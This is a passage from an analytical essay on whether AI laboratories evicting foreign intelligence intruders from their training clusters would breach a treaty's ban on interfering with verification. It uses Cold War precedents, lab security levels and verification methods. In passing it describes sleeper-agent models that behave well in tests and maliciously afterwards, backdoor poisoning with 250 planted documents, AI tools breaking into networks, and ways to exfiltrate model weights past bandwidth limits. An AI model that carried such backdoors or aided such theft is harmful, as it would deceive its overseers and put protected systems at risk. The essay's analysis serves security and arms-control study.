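A missile on a test flight radios measurements, called telemetry, to its engineers on the ground. A foreign state with suitable antennas or satellites can record them too. *SALT II: Verification* (Milburn and Watman, 1979) explained that measurements of fuel flow offered one way to calculate a missile's range, its launch-weight (the weight of the fully loaded missile) and its throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and the devices that release them). SALT II used launch-weight and throw-weight to separate light missiles from heavy ones, so telemetry helped to check limits that could not be checked from photographs of a silo.

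A state can also encrypt its telemetry, which is the closest Cold War equivalent to a laboratory securing its logs. In both cases, the observed party protects its own technical data and leaves the observer's equipment alone.

The 1972 agreements had no specific rule on encryption. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reported a charge that the Soviets had broken the Interim Agreement by encrypting data from tests of the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile. According to the same paper, American analysts later decoded the data and concluded that the missile had flown with some 2,000 pounds of ballast, which could be replaced with fuel to give it intercontinental range. The State Department's position in July 1979 was that encryption would be inconsistent with the agreement if it impeded verification,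 and that the government had not considered Soviet encryption to have done so. If the analysts did decode the data, that would help explain the government's view.

General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the SALT II talks, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the American side had wanted no encryption at all. In December 1978 it accepted a compromise, which became a common understanding to Article XV. Each party could transmit telemetry as it liked, including in encrypted form, but neither could engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information", for instance by encryption, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

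Rowny called this a "Catch 22". The Soviets would leave data readable only if it bore on a provision of the treaty, and then they kept out provisions that would have made more data relevant. Rowny was right that the duty to leave data readable covered only data that helped to check the treaty's limits. But he opposed the final agreement and had reason to describe it harshly, and "meaningless", his word for the rule, seems too strong for a treaty that did limit missiles by weight.

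American officials later accused the Soviets of breaking it. A January 1984 report to Congress, which Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* described as an in-depth analysis of seven issues, found that they had. The U.S. Government's *NSDD 161*, a 1985 presidential directive, reaffirmed the finding and specified that Soviet encryption had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment since 1982. This distinction reflects the treaty's unusual status, since both sides had signed it, the Reagan administration then declined to ratify it, and each side later said it would respect the limits anyway. The directive also records that encryption had continued "despite U.S. requests for corrective action". An unclassified report of February 1985 repeated the charge (Reagan Library, 1985). The State Department's *National Security Decision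 Directive 260* counts four reports on Soviet noncompliance in three years.

The rule was hard to apply because it depended on the meaning of "impedes". Milburn and Watman listed radars, infrared satellites and ships near the impact zones, which together could measure much of what telemetry revealed, and argued that this overlap made systematic evasion extremely difficult. The more Washington trusted these other sensors, the harder it was to argue that encryption had impeded verification. Washington also could not easily show that an encrypted channel had carried relevant data, because it might not be able to read the channel.

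Proving the point would have required the United States to disclose what it needed and what it could already intercept. Graybeal expected telemetry to be among the most "sensitive and dangerous" compliance questions to discuss, and warned of a "slippery slope" towards revealing American knowledge. He approved of the vague wording for the same reason. A list of the channels that had to stay readable would have shown the Soviets how much the Americans understood, and the other side can design around precise limits. The vague wording protected American secrets and left room to challenge Soviet conduct, but it also let the Soviets deny that they had impeded anything. The START treaty of 1991 largely abandoned this approach and banned most encryption of flight-test telemetry outright.

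Beijing would face the same difficulty. To prove that the eviction impeded verification, it would have to explain what its intelligence service had learned from the job logs and why its satellites and other sources could not provide the same information.

The telemetry rule does give Beijing one good argument. The common understanding on shelters adds a duty to the ban on deliberate concealment, but the one on telemetry limits encryption "in accordance with" that ban. The treaty's two parties therefore seem to have agreed that the general ban already covered deliberate denial of data needed for verification. If so, a state's right to secure its own data was limited even before anyone wrote a special rule, and a laboratory could exceed that limit by blocking access to its logs to hide an illegal training run. However, the denial must still be deliberate, and the parties started in 1979 from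 the position that each was free to encrypt.

The American government accused the Soviets of "deliberately impeding verification", which is the language of the concealment paragraph. Writers outside government used the terms more loosely. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* reported claims that the Soviets were jamming American satellites during missile tests, and treated both the jamming and the encryption as breaches of the ban on interference. A jammer sends energy into the observer's receiver, while encryption leaves the receiver working but gives it nothing useful to record.

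### Debris and the argument from effects

Koplow (2014), in *An Inference about Interference*, proposed a much wider reading of "interfere". Many arms control treaties forbid interference with national technical means, which include satellites. A weapon that destroys a satellite leaves a cloud of debris in orbit, and space is now so crowded that a new cloud would sooner or later interfere with a satellite used for verification. Koplow concludes that further debris-creating tests would already be illegal under the existing clauses. This would hold even if the testing state aimed only at a disused satellite of its own.

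Sam Black estimated in *Purposeful Interference* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that China's 2007 test increased the trackable debris in low orbit by about 25 per cent. The argument is even more attractive for a nuclear weapon in space. According to *The Anti-Satellite Threat* (Babin, Gensler and Hathaway, 2025), Russia launched a satellite in February 2022 that carried a dummy warhead for testing the components of such a weapon. If a state detonated a real one, few people would accept the defence that it had been aiming at communications satellites and destroyed the monitoring satellites by accident.

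Koplow calls the thesis surprising and a "creative re-interpretation" of the law, so it is weak evidence of how governments have understood the clause. The State Department took a narrower view in 1979. It wrote that using an anti-satellite system against American national technical means was prohibited but developing one was not, and that the Soviet programme raised no compliance question, although the Soviets had already run tests that left debris in orbit. Koplow could reply that orbits were much emptier in the 1970s. The argument also requires a treaty in force. Gleason and Riesbeck pointed out in *Noninterference with National Technical Means* that the formal prohibitions would end with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arms, which expired in February 2026.

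An earlier episode was a weak test of the idea of accidental interference. In 1975 there were reports that the Soviets had "blinded" American satellites with something like a laser. American analysts traced the events to large fires along broken gas pipelines in the Soviet Union. Washington did not raise the matter with Moscow, because it had concluded that the Soviets had done nothing questionable and that its monitoring had not suffered. Since both reasons applied, the case does not show what Washington would have said about an accident that destroyed a satellite.

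The United States has sometimes written an explicit test of intent when it wanted one. Its 2010 National Space Policy declared that "purposeful interference" with space systems infringes a nation's rights. Black observed that "purposeful" raises the burden of proof, because even the operator of a drifting satellite may not know for days whether it can be recovered, and the operator of a nearby satellite can hardly tell a malfunction from a manoeuvre. An intelligence service that loses its access to a laboratory has a similar problem. It knows at once that the account has stopped working, but not whether someone discovered it or the laboratory changed all its passwords.

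If only effects counted, evicting an intruder would be easier to classify as interference than creating space debris. Debris may take years to damage a monitoring satellite, if it ever does, while cancelling an intruder's account ends the data collection immediately. A routine patch could also end it, as could moving the logs to a machine with no network connection.

That breadth is a good reason to reject the reading. If any act that reduces what the observer can collect is interference, then the Minuteman shelters and Soviet encryption were both interference. The ban on concealment would be superfluous, and a state could avoid that ban's word "deliberate" and its exemption for current practices by complaining of interference instead. Koplow's argument does not depend on this broad reading. Debris damages the satellite itself, so it can count as interference even if the word covers only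 harm to the observer's instrument.

### Attacking a sensor and closing a door

The 1979 text and the disputes around it suggest that interference means acting on the observer's instrument, while shutting off what the instrument can detect is at most concealment. *Prohibiting Interference with Space-Based Position, Navigation, and Timing* (Kasku-Jackson, 2016) draws a similar line. It proposes a norm that would prohibit interference with navigation satellites and the systems that control them, but not with the equipment that receives their signals. The comparison is imperfect because the norm has nothing to do with verification and the receivers belong to the side that loses the service, but it illustrates that a rule can protect an instrument without guaranteeing that it will always be useful.

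An eviction combines several acts, and they do not all fall on the same side of this line. Cancelling the stolen administrator account and repairing the flaw that let the intruder in both block the intruder's access. At the other extreme, the laboratory or its government might break into and disable the server in China from which the service ran its operation. That would be an attack on the observer's own equipment, and if the treaty protects the operation at all, it is hard to see how the attack would not be interference.

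Removing a program an intruder has installed is the difficult case, because it destroys the observer's instrument on the laboratory's own machines. But nobody can clean a server without deleting what an intruder has left there. If the clause protected the program, the laboratory would in effect have to host it, which is a far heavier duty than leaving a satellite alone. The negotiators needed a separate common understanding to deal with weather shelters, so they would probably have spelled out a duty of that kind. A judge could still decide otherwise, because the clause has no exception for instruments installed where they don't belong.

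In the opening example, the Chinese service relied on a stolen account, so the laboratory could shut it out without destroying anything of China's. On balance, cancelling the account and patching the flaw are better judged under the rule on concealment, where the laboratory's purpose counts in its favour. Beijing would object that a cancelled account is useless, so cancelling it is equivalent to breaking a sensor. But an antenna that records only encrypted telemetry is useless too, and the American government treated the encryption as concealment.

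### Cable taps, bugs and agents

During the Cold War, states also found foreign instruments on their own equipment and removed them. In the 1970s, American submarine crews placed a recording device on a Soviet military cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk. Ronald Pelton, a former employee of the US National Security Agency, sold the secret to Moscow, and around 1981 the Soviets recovered the device. The ABM Treaty, then in force, barred them from interfering with American national technical means. If removing a hidden instrument from one's own cable counted as interference, the United States had at least a partial basis for a complaint.

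The published American accusations show no sign of a complaint about the tap. The violations named in the February 1985 report held by the Reagan Library include breaches of the rules on chemical and biological weapons, telemetry encryption and missile modernisation, but none concerns the tap. The State Department's 1979 list of questions that each side had raised in the commission ends two years before the Soviets recovered the device. It mentions silos, radars, shelters and leaks to the press, but no tap, bug or agent.

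Embassy bugs are a less informative precedent. In 1984 American technicians found Soviet listening devices in typewriters at the embassy in Moscow and removed them, and the Soviet government is not known to have accused the United States of interfering with verification. Such an accusation would have been weak because diplomatic law makes an embassy inviolable, so the bugs could hardly have met the condition that means of verification operate lawfully. There is also no reason to think the Soviets planted them to count missiles.

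The clause probably doesn't cover expelling human agents, because a person is not a "technical" means. Graybeal made this distinction in passing when senators asked how the Soviets could check that old American silos were out of use. Graybeal answered that the Soviets had their national technical means and could also read county records or drive out and look. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, added that the Soviets would never admit that the treaties provided for verification by reading *Time* magazine. When the United States ordered 55 Soviet diplomats to leave in October 1986, the quarrel was about espionage, and neither government is known to have described it as a dispute over verification.

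The cable tap is the nearest precedent for an eviction, but the silence about it is weak evidence that states may remove such devices freely, because Washington had other reasons to say nothing. A complaint would have confirmed an operation it was still trying to keep secret, and Graybeal regarded the protection of intelligence sources as "by far the most important" consideration in deciding what to make public. It is also unclear whether anyone used the tap to check treaty limits, or whether American lawyers would have defended it as lawful. The commission met in private, so a complaint made there might never have become public. At most, the silence suggests that neither superpower wanted to publicly claim a right to keep its devices in place.

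## What leaving an intruder in place would mean for model weights

The Soviets who recovered the American recorder from the Sea of Okhotsk could take it apart and see that it only recorded. A laboratory cannot tell from examining a stolen administrator account whether the intruder will use it only to observe. If a treaty required the laboratory to leave the Chinese service in place, the safety of the model weights would depend on what the service chose to do next.

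### What the defender knows

Security staff often discover an intruder through one odd detail, such as a login at a strange hour or a connection to an unfamiliar address. If their records are complete and unaltered, they can use them to work out which machines the intruder has reached and which files the intruder has opened. They often don't learn who the intruder is, and they rarely learn why the intruder came.

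To identify an intruder, analysts compare tools, addresses and working hours with those in earlier cases, but careful attackers plant misleading evidence. The malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces that pointed to a North Korean group, but in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Skill used to be another clue, because few groups outside governments could run a large operation, but AI has weakened it. Fortune (2026) reported that attackers without much technical skill can now launch automated attacks on thousands of systems at once. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attacker who was simply after money. The suspects in Anthropic's September threat report (2026) include state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware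 vendors and politically motivated individuals. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is also making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

AI developers have already faced this uncertainty. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that in 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. The New York Times reported a year later that executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no government ties, while some employees worried that China could do the same thing. A security test can also look just like theft until someone explains it. In September 2026 outsiders used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026)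 reports that they were researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI running such a test.

Even correctly identifying an intruder reveals little about its purpose. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, alleging that the firm sometimes broke into networks on government orders and sometimes on its own initiative, hoping to sell what it found. If such a contractor had stolen the administrator's account, it might give the job logs to the officials who count training runs and sell the weights to another customer.

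Ben Buchanan, an American scholar of cyber conflict, described the general problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). The title adapts the "security dilemma" of international relations, in which one state's defensive preparations frighten its neighbour into arming. Buchanan argues that a state that wants the option of a cyberattack in a crisis has to enter the target's networks long beforehand, because such attacks take time to prepare. A state that only wants to protect itself also has reason to enter its rivals' networks, to learn what they are planning. The two kinds of intrusion look alike in their early stages, so a state that finds one has good reason to assume that an attack is being prepared. A treaty that protected intrusions for verification would add a third motive, and intrusions made for that reason would look the same as the others early on.

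Tolerating a thief by mistake would do much more harm than evicting a harmless observer, even if, as Beijing could argue, the treaty made verification a common reason to break in and a larger share of intruders were therefore harmless. The laboratory would permanently lose control of its weights, because nobody can recall a copied file. If it evicted an observer instead, the other side would lose some information, which the two governments could discuss how to replace. A known rule protecting intruders who read job logs would also encourage thieves to start by reading them.

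Laboratories sometimes deliberately leave an intruder alone for a few days, because a hasty eviction can miss a second way in. They may also set up decoy systems to see what an intruder looks for. This is compatible with good security because the staff are watching and can evict the intruder whenever they like. A treaty duty to tolerate the intruder would take away that choice.

### From reading logs to altering a model

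The account in the opening example is dangerous because cluster administrators start and stop training jobs, and those jobs read training data and save checkpoints. An account that controls the jobs can therefore often reach the data and the weights as well. An account that could only read the log would be much safer, but an intruder who starts with limited access usually tries to extend it.

Altering a model can take very little data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model of any size a hidden flaw. The flaw did no more than make the model produce gibberish when its input contained a certain phrase. The Cipher Brief cites earlier research on "sleeper agent" models, which behaved well in tests and maliciously afterwards, and warns that China could use such techniques against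 AI systems meant for American infrastructure or defence. No public evidence shows that a state has done this to a leading laboratory's model. But a laboratory that suspected it might have to discard months of training, because it could not easily prove that the model was clean.

An intruder could also prepare to shut the cluster down. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) summarises an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. A state that suspected its rival of an illegal training run would have a strong motive for such an attack, and the MIRI draft allows sabotage as a last resort. The state would find out which run to sabotage by reading the job logs, the same files an honest verifier would read first.

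An intruder can also profit from a model without removing it. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* that China-linked hackers have run AI inside cloud systems they had broken into, using the victims' computing power and making outside monitoring harder. An intruder who controlled a laboratory's cluster might run the laboratory's unreleased model there in the same way.

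### How well laboratories can keep a state out

The usual standard for this question is a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, which interviewed about thirty experts on the theft of model weights. The report lists 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

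| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on central servers only, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Software interfaces that make copying difficult, decoy systems |
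| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output rate |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that existing commercial products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about what levels 4 and 5 require. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

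By late 2026 the two best-known American laboratories had not reached the security levels meant for state attackers. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story of 5 December 2026, relays a Financial Times report that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, saying they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Both accounts rely on the same newspaper report, but Anthropic's own assessment is consistent with them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, Anthropic designs its protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that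 use chains of previously unknown flaws. The company adds that no leading developer can yet stop those attackers.

This makes eviction more important, because a laboratory that cannot reliably keep a state service out depends on finding and removing it quickly. An evicted service may be able to return, which would limit what eviction achieves, and Arnold reports Gladstone's view that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets of American laboratories. Even so, each eviction may use up a method of entry and delays the service, which matters a great deal when it is trying to steal a large file.

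### How long it takes to copy a model

Suppose the laboratory's model has one trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The weights then fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, and copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds. Suppose also that the log of all jobs on the cluster takes up 10 megabytes, 100,000 times less.

| Outgoing speed | Weights (1 terabyte) | Job log (10 megabytes) |
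|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.08 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 8 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 80 seconds |

Checking compliance with a limit on training runs takes far less data than stealing a model. In principle, a laboratory could therefore limit its outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second and let the foreign service keep reading the log. If the laboratory searched its network thoroughly once a month, a thief who started just after one search would have about a third of the weights by the next, which is too little to run the model.

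*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists such limits on outgoing bandwidth among ten controls the company uses to protect its weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about them. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. Their value probably depends on what the cluster is for. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words of English text each second, which may suffice for a research cluster but not for a service with millions of users. A laboratory also has to copy its weights between data centres, so some of its connections must be fast.

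An unknown intruder is still dangerous even with a limit in place. An intruder with an administrator's account may be able to change the limit if it exists only in software, which is why RAND wants it built into hardware at level 4. A thief can also take the weights in less time than the table shows. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which often reduces a model's ability only slightly, cuts the time from 93 days to 46. Sending the parts through ten separate exits at 1 megabit each cuts it to less than five days.

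Whether a thief would have even five days depends on how quickly the laboratory notices. RAND states that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, but the study it cites is about how long software flaws stay secret, so it only weakly supports that claim. A recent incident at Anthropic is more direct evidence, although it involved no state and no stolen weights. In April 2026 the company learned from an outside tip that contractors at its suppliers had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. It could hardly have done so if a treaty had required it to establish first who the intruders were and what they wanted.

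Some secrets are also as small as a log. An engineer can carry a model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, out in memory. The same is true of what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. The report, also from RAND, notes that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a state that stole a year's worth of improvements could train a model about as well with about a third of the computing power.

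Such a theft would be especially damaging under a treaty that limits computing power, because the thief could build a stronger model without exceeding the limit. A cap on traffic would not stop it, because even the slowest connection in the table could carry a few pages of notes in a second or so.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, parallel to the five for weights, and identify 44 methods of attack. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people and machines hold all of it. They think ordinary companies can reach the first three levels, although the third requires separated networks and a programme against insider threats. The top two would restrict researchers' travel and conversations, and might need government help. Because insights are kept in documents, chat channels and people's heads, an intruder on an ordinary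 office network may find valuable ones without reaching the weights.

A model's answers are small too. A hundred thousand pages of text take up about 300 megabytes, which the slowest connection could carry in 40 minutes. Other developers can use such text to train their own models, which is called distillation. In September 2026 American agencies accused six China-based companies of distilling American models on a large scale, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the use of fake accounts and proxy networks. These campaigns went through the American developers' public services and required no intrusion. An intruder who could question an unreleased model would get answers that the public services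 do not offer.

Finally, limits on outgoing traffic do not prevent sabotage. An intruder can plant 250 documents in the training data, or delete a checkpoint, while sending almost nothing out.

### Why a flaw rarely stays with one intruder

A laboratory that tolerates an intruder may also have to tolerate the flaw or stolen password that let the intruder in, which other attackers can use too. In the best-known example, the US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could use the flaw for espionage. The agency's tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in 2017. Within weeks, North Korean hackers had built the tool into the WannaCry malware, which according to RAND infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Russia's military then used the tool in the NotPetya attack, which caused more than $10 billion in damage. Microsoft had released a fix before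 either attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

Some older evidence points the other way. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), another RAND study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined a collection of more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose only about 6 per cent of such a collection in a year. On that estimate, a government could leave a little-known flaw open for a year with a fairly small risk that someone else would publish it. But the figure does not count rivals who found a flaw and kept quiet, and it dates from when people had to search for flaws largely by hand.

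AI has made finding and exploiting software flaws much faster. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview developed 181 working exploits by itself in a test on the Firefox browser, according to *Pending Mythos Release Presents Unique Security Concerns* (2026) by the security company ZeroFox. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to gain access, and writing one used to take a specialist days or weeks. ZeroFox also judged that the model would struggle against well-defended systems with several layers of protection. Defenders' time to respond was already shrinking before such models existed. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023.

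Rival developers now have tools of this kind too. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and they withheld the details. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes their warning that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both companies are bringing forward their move to newer encryption, which could shut out any foreign intelligence service that has been relying on weaknesses in the old encryption, without either company knowing that the service was there. A rule that made them wait would leave those weaknesses open to every other state and criminal who found them.

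A stolen password can spread even more easily than a software flaw, because its holder can sell it. The laboratory cannot tell from a login whether the same person is still using the account.

### Recorded attempts on AI developers

The public record for 2025 and 2026 contains many warnings but few confirmed cases. No government or company is known to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a leading American laboratory's model weights by breaking into its network. The best-documented attempt by a suspected state group is one that OpenAI disclosed in October 2024. OpenAI said that a group it believed to be based in China had sent its employees emails with malicious attachments, and that its defences had blocked them.

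More recent reports concern people as much as networks. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the incidents that have made Silicon Valley take state espionage seriously. In its stock market listing filing, Anthropic told investors that applicants with false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors might pressure its existing employees. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. These precautions reflect the companies' fears and do not prove that any state has succeeded.

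Attacks on better-defended targets suggest what a laboratory would face. The Jerusalem Post relays a New York Times report of 4 December 2026 that hackers tied to China had probably used an automated AI tool, Artex, to break into several American government agencies, including sensitive networks of the CIA and the FBI. Reuters could not verify the report, and China has denied such accusations in the past. In June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described China-affiliated hackers as the greatest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year.

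The shortage of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that laboratories are safe. Victims have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But with so few confirmed cases, nobody can say how often an intruder who reads a laboratory's logs goes on to take its weights, so a drafter has to decide how much risk to accept without that figure.

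### Laws that require laboratories to protect weights

The MIRI draft does not require securing model weights, but several domestic laws do. A treaty duty to tolerate intruders would conflict with those laws.

The European Union has the most direct rule. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Developers who sign it commit to protecting unreleased weights and to reporting a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. The code's list of security measures includes tools that detect intrusions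 and a security team that responds promptly to breaches.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework. The law sets no particular standard of security, so whether a laboratory broke it by leaving an intruder in place would depend on what the laboratory had promised. However, few laboratories would publish a framework that allowed a foreign intelligence service to remain in their clusters.

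No US federal statute known to be in force requires AI developers in general to secure their weights. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as Mehta reports. Federal securities rules require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general allows a delay. A listed laboratory that left a foreign intruder near its weights might therefore have to tell its shareholders.

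The conflict would also arise on the Chinese side. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to prevent unauthorised access and data theft, and to deal promptly with flaws and intrusions. A Chinese laboratory that found an American intelligence service in its cluster would have to act under that law.

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, neither government could use its domestic law to justify failing to perform the treaty. Each would have to change its own law or risk a violation. Washington could override California's law, because federal treaties and statutes take precedence over state law, but it could not override the European Union's rules, which apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe. If the Union stayed outside the treaty, an American laboratory might face a European fine for leaving the intruder in place, while its government might face a complaint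 from Beijing if the laboratory removed the intruder.

The training limits in the MIRI draft would narrow this conflict over time. The European duty presumptively applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's law to those above 10<sup>26</sup>, while the draft prohibits new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup>. The duties would then mostly cover models trained before the treaty took effect. Because nobody could lawfully train comparable models, a state that wanted one would have more reason than before to steal it.

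## What verification loses when an intruder is expelled

Before the laboratory cancelled the administrator's account, Beijing could read the job logs and follow each training run as it happened. After the eviction, it has to rely on what it can learn from outside, which is not much help in verifying a treaty that limits computation. A government that asks for its access to be protected therefore has a serious argument, even if the intrusion also exposes the model weights to theft.

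### What the job logs show

Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips compute, and electricity use gives only a rough idea of how hard the chips are working. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that a state can learn the "broad shape" of another state's activities, such as its investment in chips and power, without that state's cooperation. It describes these methods as "of limited use" for verifying rules about what the chips compute.

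Job logs can fill that gap. The computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed used, and the running time. Suppose the log shows a single training run on 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that speed. After ten days the run has used about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which the MIRI draft permits under monitoring. After fifteen days it has passed the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, though satellite images would look the same on both days.

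Expelling an intruder could also remove an early warning. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control for AI, Daley (2026) writes that a system that detects a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". An intruder who reads the log on the twelfth day of a run could give a warning while there is still time to stop it.

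Spies have helped to interpret photographs before. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American U-2 aircraft photographed construction sites on the island. According to Christopher Baker's *Tolerance of International Espionage* (2003), the pictures confirmed that these were missile sites only after an informant in the Soviet military had supplied drawings of similar sites in Russia.

### What an intruder adds to other methods

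*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Aaron Scher later became a lead author of the MIRI draft. The table lists the main methods the paper discusses and what an intruder with a stolen administrator account might contribute to each.

| Method | What it can establish | What an intruder might add |
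|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | Where declared chips are | Orders and network records that point to undeclared chips |
| Compute accounting, a register of what each chip has done | Whether declared work leaves enough spare chip time for a violation | The laboratory's own logs, to compare with the register |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | Whether the work was what the owner declared | Hints about which jobs to sample |
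| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one model together | Signs that someone has changed the connections |
| Tests of a model | How the submitted model behaves | Evidence that the laboratory uses a different model |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Plans, practices and intentions | Documents that support or contradict a witness |

The intruder adds most to methods that start from the owner's own declarations. Submitting a false register of chip use is much riskier if the other side may have read the original logs. The intruder adds little to methods that rely on physical limits or repeated computation.

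Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for combining secret intelligence with open checks. Mauricio Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that international inspectors looking for secret nuclear facilities receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and then investigate the suspected sites. An earlier inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon despite inspections. The strongest later system has had no known major failure.

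A tip doesn't have to come from a reliable or permanent source, because the inspectors check it themselves. A tip also lets the spying state act on what it knows without publishing how it found out. But tips are useful only if inspectors can follow them up. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China each appear to have a veto over challenge inspections of their own laboratories, so a tip might not lead to an inspection. Each government would then depend more on its own spies.

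To monitor every running copy of a model, Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep its weights inside one data centre and monitoring that centre closely. This method would work less well if laboratories had to leave intruders alone, because if the weights can leave unnoticed, nobody knows how many copies are running or where. Scher and Thiergart also list protecting weights against theft among the preparations that must start early. A laboratory that evicts intruders therefore maintains one of the conditions for verification, even though it also closes off one of the other side's sources of information.

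The case for relying on intrusion is strongest over the next few years. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. They would need special hardware in data centres and a jointly verified facility for checking confidential work. Scher and Thiergart write that most methods they cover need years of research, although physical access can often substitute for missing technology. If a treaty took effect before the hardware was ready and without generous inspection rights, an intruder's logs might be the best evidence either side had.

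However, Harack and colleagues count intelligence operations, as well as satellites, among the methods a state can use without cooperation, so their judgment that such methods are of limited use applies to spying too. Beijing could answer that most spies never reach the job logs and that its own service did. That may be true of one laboratory in one month, but a treaty needs similar information about every relevant laboratory for as long as it lasts.

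### Deterrence that depends on seeing the rival's projects

Some strategists would go further and build stability on mutual spying, without a treaty. The best-known plan is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power refrains from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

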